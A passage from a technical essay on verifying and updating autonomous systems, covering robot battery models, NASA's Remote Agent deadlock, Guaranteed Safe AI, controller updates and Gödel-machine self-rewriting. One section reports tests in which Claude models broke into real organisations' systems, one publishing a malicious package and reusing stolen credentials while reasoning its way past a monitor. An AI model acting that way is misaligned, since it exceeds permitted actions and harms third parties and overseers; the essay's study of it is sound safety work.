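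A layered model lets the designer state that trade-off openly. It describes common behaviour narrowly and rare behaviour more broadly, and attaches a weaker guarantee to each broader layer:

| What the door may do | What the robot guarantees |
|---|---|
| Stay closed for at most one step in a row | It completes the delivery and never runs flat outside A |
| Stay closed for at most two steps in a row | It never runs flat outside A |
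| Anything | It sends a call for help before the battery is empty |

A battery of 7 units is enough for the first two rows. In the worst case under the first rule, the robot arrives in B with 6 units and has 5 after waiting there, which is enough to enter C with the margin. If the door then stays closed for two steps, the robot leaves C with 2 units and gets home with 0. The robot would need 8 units to guarantee the delivery under the second rule as well.

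The saving grows when rare closures are long. Suppose the door normally closes for one step but occasionally for K steps. The robot needs 1 unit to reach B, 1 to wait there, 1 to enter C, K to wait in C and 2 to go home, or 5 + K in total. Guaranteeing delivery in all cases takes 4 + 2K units. For K = 10, the robot needs 15 units instead of 24.

The third row needs a new action, a radio call, because no battery is large enough for a robot in C if the door never opens. If the door stays closed for a third step while the robot is in C, which breaks the second rule, the robot still has at least 2 units and can use them to call. This guarantee depends only on the radio working and somebody answering.

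### A self model and a safety model

The robot's own parts can also stop matching the model. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system carry two models to detect this. The self model describes the system's components and how each should behave. The safety model describes the limits within which a regulator certified the system. These limits come from the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

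For example, the self model may specify that a sensor reports 20 times per second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on others. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect, because the self model must also specify what plausible data look like.

Their worked example is an uncrewed aircraft that must send its flight status to its operator at least once per second. The self model contains this rule:

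working(antenna) ↔ can send ∧ can receive

When the aircraft's health monitoring detects damage to the antenna, a monitor infers that the aircraft can no longer transmit and reports a violation of the safety model. The agent in charge then looks for a remedy, such as another way to communicate, and lands the aircraft if it finds none.

The monitor's conclusion is stronger than the rule supports. A broken antenna implies only that the aircraft cannot send or cannot receive. Fisher and colleagues allow for this at the next step, where the agent may discover that only receiving has failed and the aircraft still meets the requirement. Assuming the worst until then is cautious, but an agent that landed immediately would have ended the flight because of a loosely written line in its self model.

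This method detects when a system has left its certified limits or is about to, but it does not let the system certify itself for new conditions. Engineers would also have to write the first monitors by hand, since safety cases are long, informal documents.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in a short experiment that was the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. One component made plans, a second diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans. Less than a day into the experiment, the Executive stopped responding.

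Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used SPIN, a model checker, to find errors in the Executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that in April and May 1997 they modelled part of the Executive's core services, mainly the operations on a table in which tasks reserve the conditions they depend on. For example, a task that needs the camera on locks that condition so that another task cannot turn the camera off.

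They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, and then spent about a week on the checks. They found five errors. One concerned a background task that checks the table whenever something changes and otherwise sleeps:

1. The task looks at a counter to see whether a new event has arrived.
2. It finds none and decides to sleep.
3. An event arrives before the task falls asleep.
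4. The task sleeps anyway and misses the event.

The remedy is to prevent any interruption between looking at the counter and going to sleep.

The 1999 failure had the same pattern in a different part of the Executive. One task missed an event in the gap and went to sleep. The task that should have sent the next event was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task, so both waited forever. Programmers had written this code after the 1997 check ended, so it had never been checked with SPIN.

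The deadlock therefore does not contradict the 1997 results. It shows how easily people can overestimate what a verification covered. Havelund and colleagues had aimed to evaluate the method rather than approve the software for flight, and nobody checked the later code for an already known error.

Ordinary testing also missed the error, which had not appeared in more than 300 hours on the flight system testbed because it required an event to arrive in a very short interval. A model checker makes no assumption about which task timings are likely, so it tries unlikely orders as well as likely ones.

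After the failure, the NASA group tested whether it could have found the error. Without being told where the error was, some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines in Java over a weekend and found the deadlock with a tool called Java PathFinder. The quick result depended heavily on the people who read the code, some of whom recognised the pattern from 1997.

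The designers had also included a single command, sent from the ground or by the spacecraft's own fault protection, that could disable the whole experiment. This safeguard did not depend on knowing what might go wrong. The spacecraft stayed healthy, and a new six-hour run later that week completed the remaining 30% of the objectives.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which language models received a false description of their environment. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

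One internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped the attack when it later recognised the mistake. That may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns from earlier points in the record.

Claude Mythos 5 went further and published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning described the environment as simulated throughout the run.

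Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed the attacks to what the models appeared to believe. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation as too simple. When it showed single results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Adding clearer signs that the system was real to the record had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

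Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong about which actions it had permission to take, so a false belief about the environment does not explain its error either. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

If an agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or on the real internet, the belief states from the section on synthesis suggest a stricter rule, under which an action is safe only if it is safe in both. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work in either case, but it did not require the step to be harmless in both.

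Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions during the run reliably caught the behaviour. A firewall can block every outside connection without determining whether the internet behind it is real.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A delivery robot's designer can list its rooms and doors. Whether anyone can write an adequate model for a far more capable system, which may act on people, markets and living things, is in dispute. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to try. Their approach has three parts:

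- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

The evidence can be a proof that nothing bad can happen, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as the computer does more work. The world model can also combine uncertainty that has known probabilities, such as the door being "closed 10% of the time", with uncertainty that doesn't, such as the door being "open or closed".

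The definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where possible, the model should include too many possibilities rather than too few. It can therefore be inaccurate without making the guarantee false, as long as it includes everything the world may actually do.

Their main argument is that tests cannot provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger.

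Even good test results may not hold if the world changes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The evidence for that failure rate is also weaker than it looks, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

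They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But drivers, attackers and other AI systems can change their behaviour in response to a new design, unlike the loads and materials that bridge engineers studied.

### Doubts about modelling the open world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where harm happens. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the lander would land.

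By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson considers a proof that a given DNA sequence is harmless, which would seem to require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

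The simulation would also need a starting state. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

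These figures count against any plan to simulate whole people. But according to a comment published with Dickson's essay, the proposals the essay criticises are narrower. One is for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and another is for a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

The synthesiser's specification could be a list of forbidden sequences. The verifier would then have to model the machine and its software but not the human body. However, the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of the danger such lists can capture, which cannot be determined by a proof about the machine.

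Deliberately broad models are another way to avoid the need for accuracy, but they can be too broad to permit useful work, as with the unrestricted door. A useful guarantee exists only if some model is broad enough to be true and narrow enough to permit that work.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine they receive is the one described in the proof, with no hidden fault or backdoor. A customer using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. This problem remains even if the world model is perfect, and solving it requires physical inspection or trusted hardware.

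### Design time or run time

Established methods of risk analysis assume that engineers can identify all causes of danger during design and build in a countermeasure for each. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) consider this unrealistic for autonomous systems because their environments are too complex. Some uncertainty would remain even with better sensors, and a system may meet situations for which its designers had no concepts.

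Their architecture for an autonomous car still uses a model for planning. Neural networks first identify objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and a second component uses the results to build and continuously update a model of the surroundings. They expect more of the safety work to move to checks during operation. They regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to evaluate a whole system of many interacting agents.

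Dalrymple and colleagues would object that tests provide little evidence about conditions that differ from those tested. Sifakis and Harel partly agree, since they call for much stronger testing methods and clear criteria of success.

A model built during operation includes the pedestrian who is actually there, but it still needs assumptions about what the pedestrian will do next, and designers have to choose those in advance. The robot in C had an up-to-date model of the door's position at every step, but it did not have enough charge to survive an error in the rule about the door's next position. Only an analysis before the trip could have ensured that it had enough.

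### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, funds work on the approach through a £59 million programme. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first.

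The programme has since changed direction twice. As Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled its plan to fund specialised ones. It moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

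Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by producing verified software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

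The stated reasons for the change do not include modelling the physical world having proved impossible, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But it does move the work to cybersecurity, where their objections are weakest. A program's source code is already a formal object, and researchers have shown that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood expert attackers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would be little evidence of whether anyone can model an epidemic or a crowded street.

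The thesis still has the wider aim of a common mathematical language for many kinds of models, including ones with continuous motion, random events and neural networks. For complex scientific subjects such as climate and epidemiology, it suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully.

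The new plan includes some of the run-time defences that Sifakis and Harel favour. Software would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and report safety-relevant differences. For physical systems, the thesis describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a unit, much like the SOTER design for drones.

Dalrymple has moved on to a different approach to AI safety, as described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, but remains a technical adviser to the programme. Work on its physical applications continues only in projects from the first round, a few of which may be extended. One team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. It is now building and testing tools based on these models with industrial partners. The programme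 is due to end in late 2027.

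## Changing the task or the controller during operation

A system that runs for months will receive new orders, and its designers will correct its model. If either happens during a task, the system needs a new strategy, but it can't start that strategy as if the run had just begun. It may have already done part of the old task, and a strategy that doesn't account for this will repeat the work. Its current state may also lie outside the winning region of the new problem, in which case the new strategy guarantees nothing.

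Restarting can also erase information that safety depends on. *Morpheus* (Saur, Guha and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem in controllers that direct traffic in a computer network. If an operator halts the old controller and starts a new one, the new one may have no record of the machines that a firewall had blocked, so it lets their traffic through. The paper proposes that a programmer write a function to fill the new controller's memory from the old one's.

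### Adding a goal to a task in progress

The first section described a robot that receives an order to charge while it is on its way back from C. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo and colleagues define what the new strategy must achieve in such a case. Let h be the history so far. However the environment behaves from now on, the whole trace, including h, must have a prefix that satisfies the old goal, and the part after h must have a prefix that satisfies the new goal.

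The algorithm has four steps:

1. Build a deterministic automaton for each goal. The delivery needs three states and "eventually charge" needs two.
2. Run the old goal's automaton through h, and use the state it reaches as its new initial state. For the robot, this is "C visited but no return to A yet".
3. Combine the two automata into one game.
4. Solve the game. If its initial position is in the winning region, return the strategy. If not, report that no strategy can guarantee both goals.

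De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the change preserves the old guarantee. The combined strategy, which follows the old strategy until h has occurred and the new one afterwards, wins for the old goal from the start of the run. The old strategy remains in use and achieves the goal on runs that do not begin with h, and the new strategy achieves it on runs that do.

The theorem covers goals that a finite run can complete, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep to a lasting limit such as its battery rule. A designer can enforce the limit by removing every unsafe move from the game before step 4.

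Incremental synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goals, like ordinary synthesis, but the time grows only polynomially with the length of the history. The system doesn't need to store the history if it advances each automaton by one state after every action.

A program could instead rewrite the old goal after each step by formula progression, as described earlier. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this does not add a third exponential to the running time, because the original automaton, started from a different state, accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rewritten formula. However, a program that builds automata for the rewritten formulas from scratch repeats the most computationally intensive part of synthesis each time a goal arrives.

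They compared this approach with stored automata on four families of benchmarks, two of which they invented. At each step, the agent performed one action and received one new goal. Each program had a time limit of one hour per instance.

| Benchmark family | Goals offered | Added with stored automata | Added with rebuilt automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping plants alive | 300 | 197 | 128 |
| Operating a binary counter | 150 | 65 | 42 |
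| Serving requests | 480 | 404 | 324 |
| Driving with tyres that may go flat | 300 | 226 | 198 |
| Total | 1,230 | 892 | 692 |

Storing the automata also saved time on the goals that both programs added. With a single plant, the average time per goal fell from 155 seconds to 9. Neither program added any goals for counters with 9 or 10 bits, because both ran out of time while building the first automaton.

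### Replacing one specification with another

Sometimes the new specification replaces the old one. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) gives the example of a satellite that collects measurements from base stations on Mars and sends instructions back. If one station fails, the satellite needs a new specification, or it will wait forever for that station's data. But the old specification may still require the satellite to send an instruction to another station, and after a simple restart it might never do so.

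Under their logic, LiveLTL, the new system must meet unfinished obligations of this kind. The old specification creates no further obligations after the update, so its "always" rules lapse. The delivery robot's battery limit would therefore stop applying unless the designer repeated it in the new specification.

An update can be designed for one known history or for any moment in the old system's run. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. In the experiments, all nine changes between robot missions and eight of the twelve changes to other systems could happen at any moment.

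The remaining four changes were possible only in some situations. One extended an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among clients, from two clients to three. This change was possible for 6 of the 11 sets of obligations the old arbiter could have. It can fail because the arbiter may grant access only on request. If a client made a request just before the update, the old specification requires the new arbiter to grant it, but the new specification has no record of the request and forbids the grant.

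### Dynamic controller update

A system may have to finish something, or load new software, before it can follow a new specification. Leandro Nahabedian, Sebastián Uchitel and colleagues therefore use the synthesis tool to determine when to switch. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) presents their method in general form. The method computes a controller that takes the system from the old specification to the new one, and it guarantees that the change is safe and eventually happens.

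Four events divide the update into stages:

| Event | What happens | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| hotSwap | The new controller replaces the running one | Something outside the controller |
| stopOld | The old specification stops being guaranteed | The new controller |
| reconfig | The system's software or its model of the environment changes | The new controller |
| startNew | The new specification starts being guaranteed | The new controller |

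The new controller initially behaves like the old one, so hotSwap can come at any time. A function supplies its starting state from the old controller's current state. A correct update meets four conditions, in which φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does:

1. The old specification holds until stopOld: φ_old W stopOld.
2. The transition requirement Θ, which the user writes, holds.
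3. The new specification holds from startNew onwards: G(startNew → φ_new).
4. After hotSwap, the other three events all eventually occur: G(hotSwap → F stopOld ∧ F reconfig ∧ F startNew).

The standard transition requirement is that one specification must always be in force:

Θ = G(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

The fluent OldStopped becomes true when stopOld occurs, NewStarted becomes true when startNew occurs, and both then stay true. The controller therefore has to start the new specification before it stops the old one, and the system must briefly satisfy both.

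### A delivery drone that changes its mission in flight

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) applies the method to drones. In its main example, a drone carries three types of package around a circuit from A to B to C and back to A. It must never fly empty, because it needs a minimum weight. During the flight, the operator adds a fourth location, D, and changes the destinations.

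Nobody knows in advance where the drone will be when synthesis finishes, so the new controller must work from every state the old one can reach. In one case, the drone has already left C with package 2, and the new controller switches to the new mission at once and delivers the package under the new rules.

In another case the drone is still on its way to C with packages 1 and 3, which the old mission would have dropped there. The controller again switches at once, and the new rules forbid dropping those packages at C. The drone keeps them, picks up package 2 and continues with all three.

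Now suppose the new mission also forbids carrying three packages. If the drone is on its way to C with packages 1 and 3, an immediate switch would leave it unable to pick up package 2. The controller therefore follows the old mission until the drone has dropped packages 1 and 3 at C and picked up package 2. It then switches to the new mission and sends the drone to B instead of A.

For missions with tasks as well as limits, Zudaire and colleagues change the first condition so that only the old limits must hold until stopOld. The drone may then abandon a delivery that the old mission required. A user who wants the drone to complete it must specify this in the transition requirement. Incremental synthesis, by contrast, keeps the old goal unless someone drops it.

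### Specifications that contradict each other

Sometimes no state satisfies both the old and the new specification. In another of Zudaire and colleagues' examples, a drone patrols the left side of a grid while the right side is a no-fly zone. The operator then moves the patrol to the right and the no-fly zone to the left. Every cell is in the no-fly zone of one mission or the other, so no update can meet the standard transition requirement.

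The user can write a rule for the period between stopOld and startNew, for example that the drone may cross only along the bottom row. With no requirement for that period, the drone would be allowed to do anything.

In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues update a hospital's workflow for cancer treatment, in which a nurse may give medicine only after a doctor has signed the prescription. With no transition requirement, the synthesized update allowed the nurse to give medicine without a signed prescription after the old rules had stopped and before the new ones had started.

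The hospital example also shows that an update needs care when the new model includes facts that the old one did not. The new rules forbid a doctor to prescribe medicine while test results are waiting to be read, but the old workflow never recorded whether results had arrived. If the update assumed that none had, a doctor could prescribe without looking at results that were already there. Nahabedian and colleagues therefore require staff to examine any tests before the new rules start.

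An update can also be impossible. If the new rules may take effect only for patients who have no prescription yet, no controller can update the workflow for a patient who already has one.

### Real and simulated flights

Zudaire and colleagues tested four mission changes. A laptop on the ground computed each new controller and sent it to the aircraft during the flight.

| Change of mission | Aircraft | Locations | Time to compute the update |
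|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol new areas with a different no-fly zone | Real quadcopter | 163 | 7.4 s |
| Map half of an area because the battery is draining too fast | Simulated plane | 1,251 | 1.8 s |
| Take a closer look at a possible fire | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 36.8 s |
| Search for a red object instead of patrolling | Real quadcopter | 48 | 15 s |

No update needed more than 55 MB of memory. The two simulated missions have many more locations, but their models handle locations one at a time, which keeps the synthesis problem small.

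In the fire mission, the controller took over while the quadcopter was flying between two locations. It stopped the old mission immediately, waited until the quadcopter arrived, reset its list of locations and started the new mission. Before it loaded the new camera software, it also made the quadcopter spin once, because no requirement forbade this. The spin was harmless, but other unnecessary actions might cause harm.

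The flights show that this kind of update can work on a small real aircraft, but each test involved only one aircraft and treated the software change as a single step. A larger system might have to replace several components in sequence, with risks at each stage.

### When the door rule changes during a trip

In the drone and hospital examples, people changed what they wanted, and the old guarantee remained valid until the controller gave it up. A correction to the model is more urgent. Suppose the delivery robot, with its battery of 6 units, receives a message during a trip that the door may stay closed for two steps in a row instead of one. The charge it needs to be sure of staying within its limit changes as follows:

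| Situation | Door closed for at most one step | Door closed for at most two steps |
|---|---|---|
| In B, staying safe by going home | 1 | 1 |
| In B, moving to C through the open door | 4 | 5 |
| In C with the door open | 2 | 2 |
| In C with the door just closed | 3 | 4 |

If the message arrives while the robot is in B with 5 units of charge, the robot can return to A and stay safe. If the door is open, it can even complete the delivery, with exactly enough charge. If the door is closed, the robot should return to A, because it will have at most 4 units by the time the door opens. It can't guarantee a delivery from A under the new rule, since that takes a battery of 8 units.

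If the message arrives while the robot is in C with 3 units and the door has just closed behind it, no new strategy can guarantee safety. The robot can only wait, and it will be stranded unless the door opens at the next step, in which case it will get home with an empty battery. Of the 35 states that were safe under the old rule, only this one is unsafe under the new rule, but the old strategy can lead the robot there, as in the run in the previous section.

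A system should therefore switch to a new strategy only from a state in the new winning region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) applies the same rule to systems with continuous motion. Its method chooses among several backup controllers, each with a certified region of states from which it can recover the system. One backup controller may take over from another only if the current state is inside the new controller's region.

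A drone outside the new winning region can continue its old mission until it reaches a suitable state. The robot in C cannot do this, because its old guarantee depended on a rule now known to be false, and waiting uses charge. The safety margin described earlier would have prevented the problem.

Computing a new strategy also takes time. In the fire mission, it took 36.8 seconds. If the robot waited that long in B with 5 units of battery, and each wait took 5 seconds as in an earlier example, its battery would be empty before the computation finished. The robot's own model is small enough to solve much faster, but a model of a whole building might not be. Going home from B is safe under both rules, so the robot should do that first and compute the new strategy afterwards.

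A system can save time by keeping verified controllers for later use. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that reuses an existing controller or has a language model write a new one. In either case, a verifier checks the controller against a model of the particular environment before the system uses it.

The robot's shield has to change together with its strategy. With its old thresholds, the shield would still allow a move into C with 4 units. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues more generally that when a robot's policy, monitor or backup controller changes, detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible have to be checked together.

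### When old and new goals conflict

Under the new door rule, the robot can guarantee that it stays within its limit but not that it delivers to C. It should stay within the limit and treat the delivery as best effort, like the robot with a battery of 5 units in the section on synthesis.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) similarly looks for the strongest guarantees the system can still give when an environment assumption fails. If there are several strongest sets of guarantees, the method does not rank them. Letting people rank the guarantees is future work.

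*Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ranking for goals. The agent keeps an ordered list of goals that it can guarantee together. When someone proposes a new goal at a given rank, the program rejects it if the agent can't guarantee it together with every goal above it. Otherwise, the program goes through the lower goals in order and keeps each one that the agent can still guarantee along with those already kept.

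For example, suppose an agent has goals 1 to 4 and receives a new goal ranked just below goal 1. If the agent can guarantee goals 1 and 2 together with the new goal, but not goal 3 as well, the program drops goal 3. It then tests goal 4 and keeps it if the agent can guarantee it along with the remaining goals.

The method assumes that the model of the world stays the same. If the door rule changed, the robot could still run the same kind of check on its whole list, with the limit enforced separately. If it had parcels for B and C, it would keep the delivery to B and drop the guarantee for C.

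Going through the list requires solving one synthesis problem per lower goal, whereas finding the largest possible set of goals could mean trying every combination, or 1,024 combinations for ten goals. However, the simpler method can let one highly ranked goal displace any number of lower ones. In De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments on the tyre benchmarks, it again helped to store automata, especially for goals added at the highest rank. The program that stored automata added 105 of 180 such goals, compared with 77 for the program that rebuilt them.

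Both the ranking and the decision to propose a goal come from outside the program. The program also doesn't restore a dropped goal automatically when it becomes possible again. If an engineer later fitted the robot with a battery of 8 units, someone would have to resubmit the delivery to C.

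## Approving changes to a system's own program by proof

In the previous section, a synthesis tool outside the controller computed each replacement. A system may also rewrite its own program, including the gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes. A bad change can then disable the gate that would have stopped the next one. A strict designer could require a proof that every change is an improvement.

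### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that works this way. Its initial software includes a problem solver, which acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning program. It also includes a proof searcher, which looks for a new program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile. Once the searcher finds such a proof, switchprog takes over and may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

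The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- **Rewards and costs:** what each input is worth, and what each computation and action costs
- **Environment:** how future inputs may depend on the machine's outputs
- **Initial state:** what the memory contains at the start, including the program itself
- **Utility:** what the machine should maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life

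Standard axioms for arithmetic and probability complete the list.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, so every step is valid. Each program w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every program with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/1,024 that needs a million steps therefore finishes in phase 30, after at most about 2 billion steps in total.

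Before it rewrites itself, the machine must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. In simplified notation, with u for utility and t₁ for a moment shortly after the proof is complete, it is:

u(switch to switchprog at t₁) > u(keep the current program at t₁)

The current program would keep searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof of the theorem thus shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can change even its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the old one.

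A "globally optimal" machine may still fall short of the best possible program, because it has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove at all or cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Improvement is also relative to the stated utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof of higher utility from a proof that the system can now solve tasks it previously lacked the resources to solve.

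### Errors in the environment axioms

A consistent set of axioms can still be false. Suppose the delivery robot is a Gödel machine with a battery of 6 units, and its utility is the number of deliveries it can guarantee. One environment axiom is that the door never stays closed for more than one step. The designer has also given the robot the safety margin described earlier, an extra unit of charge for the move from B to C.

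The margin prevents the robot from guaranteeing a delivery, and it protects only against events that the axiom rules out. The robot could therefore prove from the axiom that removing the margin is an improvement. If the door then stays closed for two steps, the robot is stranded in C.

The error could also make the proof requirement ineffective. The machine can record its observations as theorems, and "the door was closed for two steps" contradicts the axiom. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite of its program.

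Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely event can happen without contradicting a prediction that it is unlikely, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, since both start from an assumed probability distribution over environments. The same caution applies to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which proves a newer framework equivalent to the Gödel machine and so transfers the optimality guarantee to it.

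### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

A system has trouble approving a successor that uses the same proof system, even if the axioms are true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, defines tiling agents as agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

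Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version of the problem. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a theory T, that the expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Now the untrusted component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The agent would like to argue as follows:

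1. The successor's default action is at least as good as mine.
2. According to its code, the successor departs from its default only if it has a proof in T that the alternative is at least as good.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as my default, and I can approve it.

The designers used the same argument to justify building the agent in the first place. But the agent has to carry out the argument inside T, and step 3 fails there. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", step 3 requires T to prove □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The proof is short:

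1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. Standard methods for self-reference make this possible.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ. It can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □L → φ.
4. That is what L states, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
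5. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If a theory proves, for every statement, that the statement is true whenever it is provable in the theory, then the theory proves every statement, including 0 = 1. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, such a theory would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default.

T can still prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for any statement φ it has already proved, but that rarely helps. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent with a smarter successor therefore has to approve it on general grounds, without checking each decision in advance.

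Gödel machines have the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares treat one as an agent whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" its way to any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, which the target theorem requires. This argument casts doubt even on rewrites that Schmidhuber expects to have easy proofs, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine.

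### The procrastination paradox

Simply letting the agent trust its successors creates a different problem. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

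If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't complete this argument, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The obstacle that prevents it from approving harmless rewrites also prevents it from approving this harmful one. The strategies in the section on synthesis avoid the paradox differently, by using decreasing round numbers to set a deadline.

### Ways round the obstacle

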